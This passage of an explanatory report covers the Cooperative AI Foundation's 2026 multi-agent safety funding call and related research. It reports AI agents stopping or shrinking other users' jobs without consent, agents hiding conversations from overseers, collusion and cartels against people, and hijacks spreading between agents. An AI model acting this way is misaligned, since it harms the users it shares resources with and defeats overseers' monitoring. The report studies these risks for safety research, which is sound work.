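The foundation returned to these ideas in September 2026 with a memo on governance, based on a workshop it had held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at an AI safety conference in Paris. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* sets out five areas for action:

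- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** create ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

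The recent incidents make the strongest case for monitoring. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests, and AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, so it discovered the problem through general network security. Agent IDs would have done less to prevent the OpenAI incident, where one company ran all the agents. They might have helped the software maintainer in the AISI case, who was dealing with invented people, but only if the agent could not hide its ID.

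Other researchers have adopted the report's vocabulary. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites its seven risk factors, for example, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite its three kinds of failure. The report also helped inspire a joint funding call in 2026. Its effect on companies' safety tests is harder to see. Anderson found that, 18 months after the report, the only multi-agent tests in the documents that developers publish with new models were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

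## The 2026 joint call: ten million dollars for frontier-agent research

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and three partners invited proposals on the safety of large numbers of AI agents that different people and companies build and run. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder; and Google DeepMind. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the call. The foundation and its partners offered up to $10 million, nearly three times the total of the foundation's 17 published grants.

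According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for a small project or up to $1 million for a large one. Projects last one to two years. At those maximums, $10 million would pay for ten large projects or 33 small ones. Companies can take part but cannot lead a project. The partners have not published how much each is contributing.

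Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners promised decisions in the autumn. By early December 2026 they had not announced any awards.

### Four areas of research

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* contains the full research agenda, which has four areas.

| Area | One of the questions |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Can small, cheap models stand in for the most advanced ones in large simulations? |
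| The science of agent networks | Does a population of agents change its behaviour suddenly as it grows or its members change? |
| Agent infrastructure | How can a platform revoke an agent's ID if the owner can copy, alter or merge the agent? |
| Oversight and control | Can an overseer who sees only some of the agents' messages tell that they are colluding? |

The funders put most weight on testbeds, because researchers in the other areas need realistic shared environments to compare their results.

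The question about sudden changes shows why tests of single agents can miss a danger. If a hacker takes over one agent, and every captured agent contacts ten others that each have a 9 per cent chance of falling for the same trick, each captures 0.9 others on average. The attack then dies out after taking over about ten agents. If the chance is 11 per cent, each captures 1.1 others on average, and after 50 rounds the attack is taking over about 117 new agents a round, provided there are enough left to attack. The two kinds of agent would look almost equally secure if tested alone.

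### Patchwork intelligence and contracts between agents

Besides the foundation's 2025 risk report, the funders named two documents as inspiration.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". For example, an agent that has to write a financial report could ask a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, although none of the four could produce the report alone. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because the best model is too expensive for most tasks. There might be no clear moment when the network became generally intelligent, so overseers could fail to notice.

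Part of this argument is out of date. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours, but models soon passed that limit. As individual models improve, a network becomes less likely to reach general intelligence first. The argument about cost still applies, and agents that deal with one another still need to be governed.

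Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. Agents would trade inside a controlled market, under IDs tied to their legal owners. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. An agent would have to post a bond before taking on a risky job, and would lose it if an independent overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

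The less often the overseer catches cheating, the larger the bond has to be. If an agent can gain $4,000 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in four, the bond has to exceed $16,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the overseer catches only one in 20, the bond has to exceed $80,000, which many honest owners could not afford. The market rules would therefore need good detection methods, which are among the things the joint call would fund.

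ARIA's contribution, *Scaling Trust* (2026), is more optimistic. It describes a future in which agents make and enforce contracts with one another cheaply and without a middleman. A lender's agent could prove that it had deleted a customer's financial history after deciding on a loan. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a few pence for polluting their street, an agreement too small for people to bother negotiating. ARIA plans to develop the tools in a public "Arena", where teams' agents try to complete tasks without breaking their security rules and other agents try to make them fail. ARIA believes this work can start even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

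The programme raises the same dual-use problem as the foundation's research on commitment. ARIA lists new abilities that agents could use, including hiding the true nature of their conversations from overseers, while the joint call would fund ways to detect such hidden messages. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography might help them form cartels against people.

The groups behind the three documents also overlap. Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, also worked on the foundation's 2025 report. ARIA took its van example from an essay by Krier and thanked Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, for his contributions. Their agreement on what matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

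### Three earlier grants under the new rules

The funders exclude "toy systems", meaning research that does not engage with the most advanced models under realistic conditions. This rules out projects that use simple auctions or repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, unless they have a concrete and credible method for extending the results to agents that use natural language and tools and have lasting memory.

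The funders also exclude purely conceptual, philosophical or policy work that has no technical element or plausible route to practical use. They exclude AI that helps people cooperate, as well as methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs. They explain that other programmes already cover some of these topics, so an exclusion does not always mean they think a topic is unimportant.

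Three of the foundation's earlier grants show what these rules would do.

The work Vincent Conitzer's laboratory first did under the Carnegie Mellon grant would probably not qualify for the 2026 call, because programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma are a toy system. *CoopEval*, the laboratory's later comparison of recent models, might not qualify either, because its agents only chose moves in small games. But the funders cite the laboratory's 2023 agenda, and they ask for ways to make commitments by delegating to a sub-agent whose code others can check, which is a practical version of program equilibrium. For example, a company's language model could negotiate a contract while a short program that its rival could read controlled the payments.

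The Harvard project on humanitarian negotiations would fail outright, because the funders name AI-assisted negotiation and mediation among the excluded subjects.

It is less clear whether Mia Taylor's project on spite fits the call. The funders invite research on how an agent's training data affects its cooperative tendencies, which is almost exactly Taylor's question. But a study that only measured spite in individual models might be out of scope. To qualify, Taylor might have to put a few spiteful agents into a large population and measure how much damage they do.

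Five organisations back the 2026 call, so its rules do not directly reflect the foundation's own views. The foundation could still fund excluded work separately, but its other support has become less generous. Under the foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, fellows will receive $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing, but nothing for tuition fees or living costs. Earlier rounds paid some fellows' living costs. The change especially hurts theorists, who need little computing and mostly need a salary.

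### Market failure and lock-in

In its ten-to-twenty-year statement, the foundation also asks for improvements that would be unlikely without its support. The joint call keeps that condition without the time frame. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists "philanthropic fit" among the selection criteria, meaning that a project has to address a problem that companies are unlikely to solve because of a failure of markets, coordination or incentives.

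Suppose ten companies' agents communicate through the same protocol, a set of technical rules. A thorough safety test of the protocol would cost $2 million and save each company $500,000. Together they would save $5 million, but no company would pay for the test alone, and each would like the others to pay. A charity that paid for it would produce a net gain of $3 million. If one company did half the business and stood to save $2.5 million, it would have a reason to pay for the test on its own, so the test might happen without the charity's money.

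The funders also argue that timing matters, because protocols such as A2A (Agent2Agent) are spreading rapidly and their designers tend to put usefulness before security. A protocol becomes more valuable as more agents use it, so an insecure one can be very hard to replace.

For example, suppose a protocol is worth 1 to an agent for every other agent it can reach, and a secure protocol is worth an extra 50. If 1,000 agents already use the insecure one, an agent that switches alone gives up about 1,000 to gain 50. As in a stag hunt, all of them would be better off if they switched together. The funders conclude that strengthening existing protocols is more practical than building competitors.

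Lock-in makes the call's horizon longer than its two-year project limit suggests. If companies would otherwise keep using an insecure protocol until 2037, a project that fixes it in 2028 provides nine years of benefits. Tomašev and colleagues also write that their framework is meant for large future networks rather than today's. The foundation's 2025 call had the same two-year limit.

The funders' approach to current models changed more clearly. In 2025 the foundation marked down projects that depended heavily on features of current systems that it expected to change. The 2026 rules exclude projects that neither engage with the most advanced current systems nor have a credible route to them. Researchers can satisfy both by using today's models to answer a question that will still matter after those models are replaced. The funders encourage this by asking for testbeds that come with an explanation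 of when to trust their results.

### When every user has a separate agent

Most incidents in 2026 involved agents run by a single organisation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users and share a limited resource, which is closer to the call's main concern. It compared teams of such agents with a single "coordinator" agent that served everybody, using five recent models and 77 scenarios.

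In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs to run overnight. The jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that models process, but the shared budget was 100 million. The agents had to work out from their users' messages which jobs mattered most. Across 25 scenarios of this kind, the two Claude models achieved the following percentages of the best possible result.

| Model | One agent for everybody | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot talk |
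|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Larger teams often stalled. When the number of agents rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents using OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen had a different problem. On average, they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a measure of the group's total output would have rewarded agents for interfering with other users' jobs.

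In another set of scenarios, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and one user had a special request. In at least 94 per cent of completed team runs, that request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs, depending on the model. When Opus 5's failed runs were repeated with a simple software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were repeated without the check.

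Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message one another. Better instructions there raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a coordinator without the extra instructions.

These results support the funders' preference for realistic tests. A prisoner's dilemma cannot test whether an agent reads its messages before placing an order. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that GovSim and *CoopEval* measure points in a game, whereas their study measures what users get. But their scenarios left room for sensible compromises, and most of the failures they found came from poor attention and follow-through. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents whose owners have strong reasons to bluff or threaten.

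This research also may not need charitable funding. A food-delivery company would want its customers' agents to read their messages, and Anthropic's fellowship programme produced the study without money from the joint call. The case for outside funding is stronger where nobody controls the shared system. Paliskara and colleagues warn that such systems may have no one who can appoint a lead agent or give every agent the same instructions. For the same reason, the funders exclude solutions that depend on one party controlling all the agents.

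Cost is another obstacle. A team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens to run the 74 scenarios of the study's planned public benchmark once. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million, one run would cost $3,400 and 20 would cost $68,000, nearly a quarter of a small grant. This is a good reason for the call to offer larger grants than the foundation usually does, and to look for cheaper substitutes for expensive models.

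### A correction, or a retreat from theory?

The best argument for the new rules is that the foundation had doubts about the earlier research, expressed in its 2025 report and in Cecilia Elena Tilli's criticism of toy games. After these warnings, funders would have needed a good reason to keep paying for small games. The joint call cites Tilli's later work on the properties of agents.

The call also covers theory, including a formal definition of a "collective agent" (a group with goals or abilities its members lack) that researchers can apply to real systems. ARIA has a separate programme backed by nearly £50 million, and ARIA (2026) invited applications from three research centres and four to 12 teams for its fundamental research. Their subjects include when being able to simulate other agents or make credible commitments provably allows better outcomes, which is close to what Conitzer's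 laboratory studies. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes an early project on whether language-model agents can design, negotiate and follow rules drawn from game theory.

But ARIA mainly wants security that engineers can prove and build, and in February 2026 it removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of its research plan. Some of the foundation's most distinctive subjects do not fit either programme easily. Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals, for example, are for agents that can bind themselves in ways that current models mostly cannot. Researchers could test whether today's models understand these ideas, but a proposal to study whether the ideas would prevent a war between much more capable systems would have to promise an experiment that nobody can yet run.

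Other organisations are also taking an interest in the subjects that the call favours. Anthropic has run its own experiments on conflict between agents. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) offered prizes in November for projects in four tracks named after the call's four areas, and cited the July attack on Hugging Face as the reason. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also covers collusion and coordination among agents, although the institute was narrowing that programme to a few exceptional projects. A funder that looks for neglected work should therefore expect realistic research on agents to become less neglected, although interest does not guarantee funding and a weekend contest cannot replace a two-year study.

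The rules are a sound correction for experiments but a poor fit for bargaining theory. Excluding games that have no route to real agents should remove a good deal of weak research. The loss is mostly in conceptual work, which is cheap to fund. One $300,000 grant would pay for more than 20 grants the size of the one that funded Akbir Khan's work on opponent shaping, so the foundation could keep a small theory programme alongside the joint call without giving up much. The effect of the rules also depends on what reviewers accept as a "credible" route to realistic agents, and the awards will provide the first evidence of that.

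### A developer among the funders

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) states, "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." This is true in practice, because a company can test its own agents thoroughly without learning how they will treat a competitor's. It is also reasonable for a company that profits from agents to help pay for research on their risks.

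But Google has a large stake in the results. It sells AI agents, and it introduced A2A in 2025 before handing the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software. Google's researchers wrote one of the three documents that inspired the call, and two of the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees work at Google DeepMind.

The call has some safeguards. Schmidt Sciences manages it, and researchers normally keep the rights to what they produce with its awards. The funders were also willing to cite A2A as their example of a protocol that puts usefulness before security.

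However, a company that helps decide which questions are in scope can influence research without interfering in any project. The call excludes work on unequal access to agents and on the concentration of power, which the funders describe as a separate agenda. Tomašev and colleagues treat both as serious problems. They propose taxing excessive accumulation of computing power and preventing any owner of agents from gaining too much control of the market. Google's interests may differ more from the public's on these subjects than on most of those the call covers. There is no evidence that Google asked for the exclusion, and its own researchers raised these problems openly.

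The grant terms could matter too, because each funder may add conditions to its awards. Schmidt Sciences funds long projects one year at a time and does not guarantee the later years. A team that found an embarrassing flaw in a Google product might reasonably want to know who decides on its next payment. The partners could address this by naming each project's funder and publishing any limits on what researchers may report.

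Google could also contribute data from real deployments, which is hard to buy. The funders want testbeds based on such data, but most of it belongs to companies, and the published terms do not include access for researchers.
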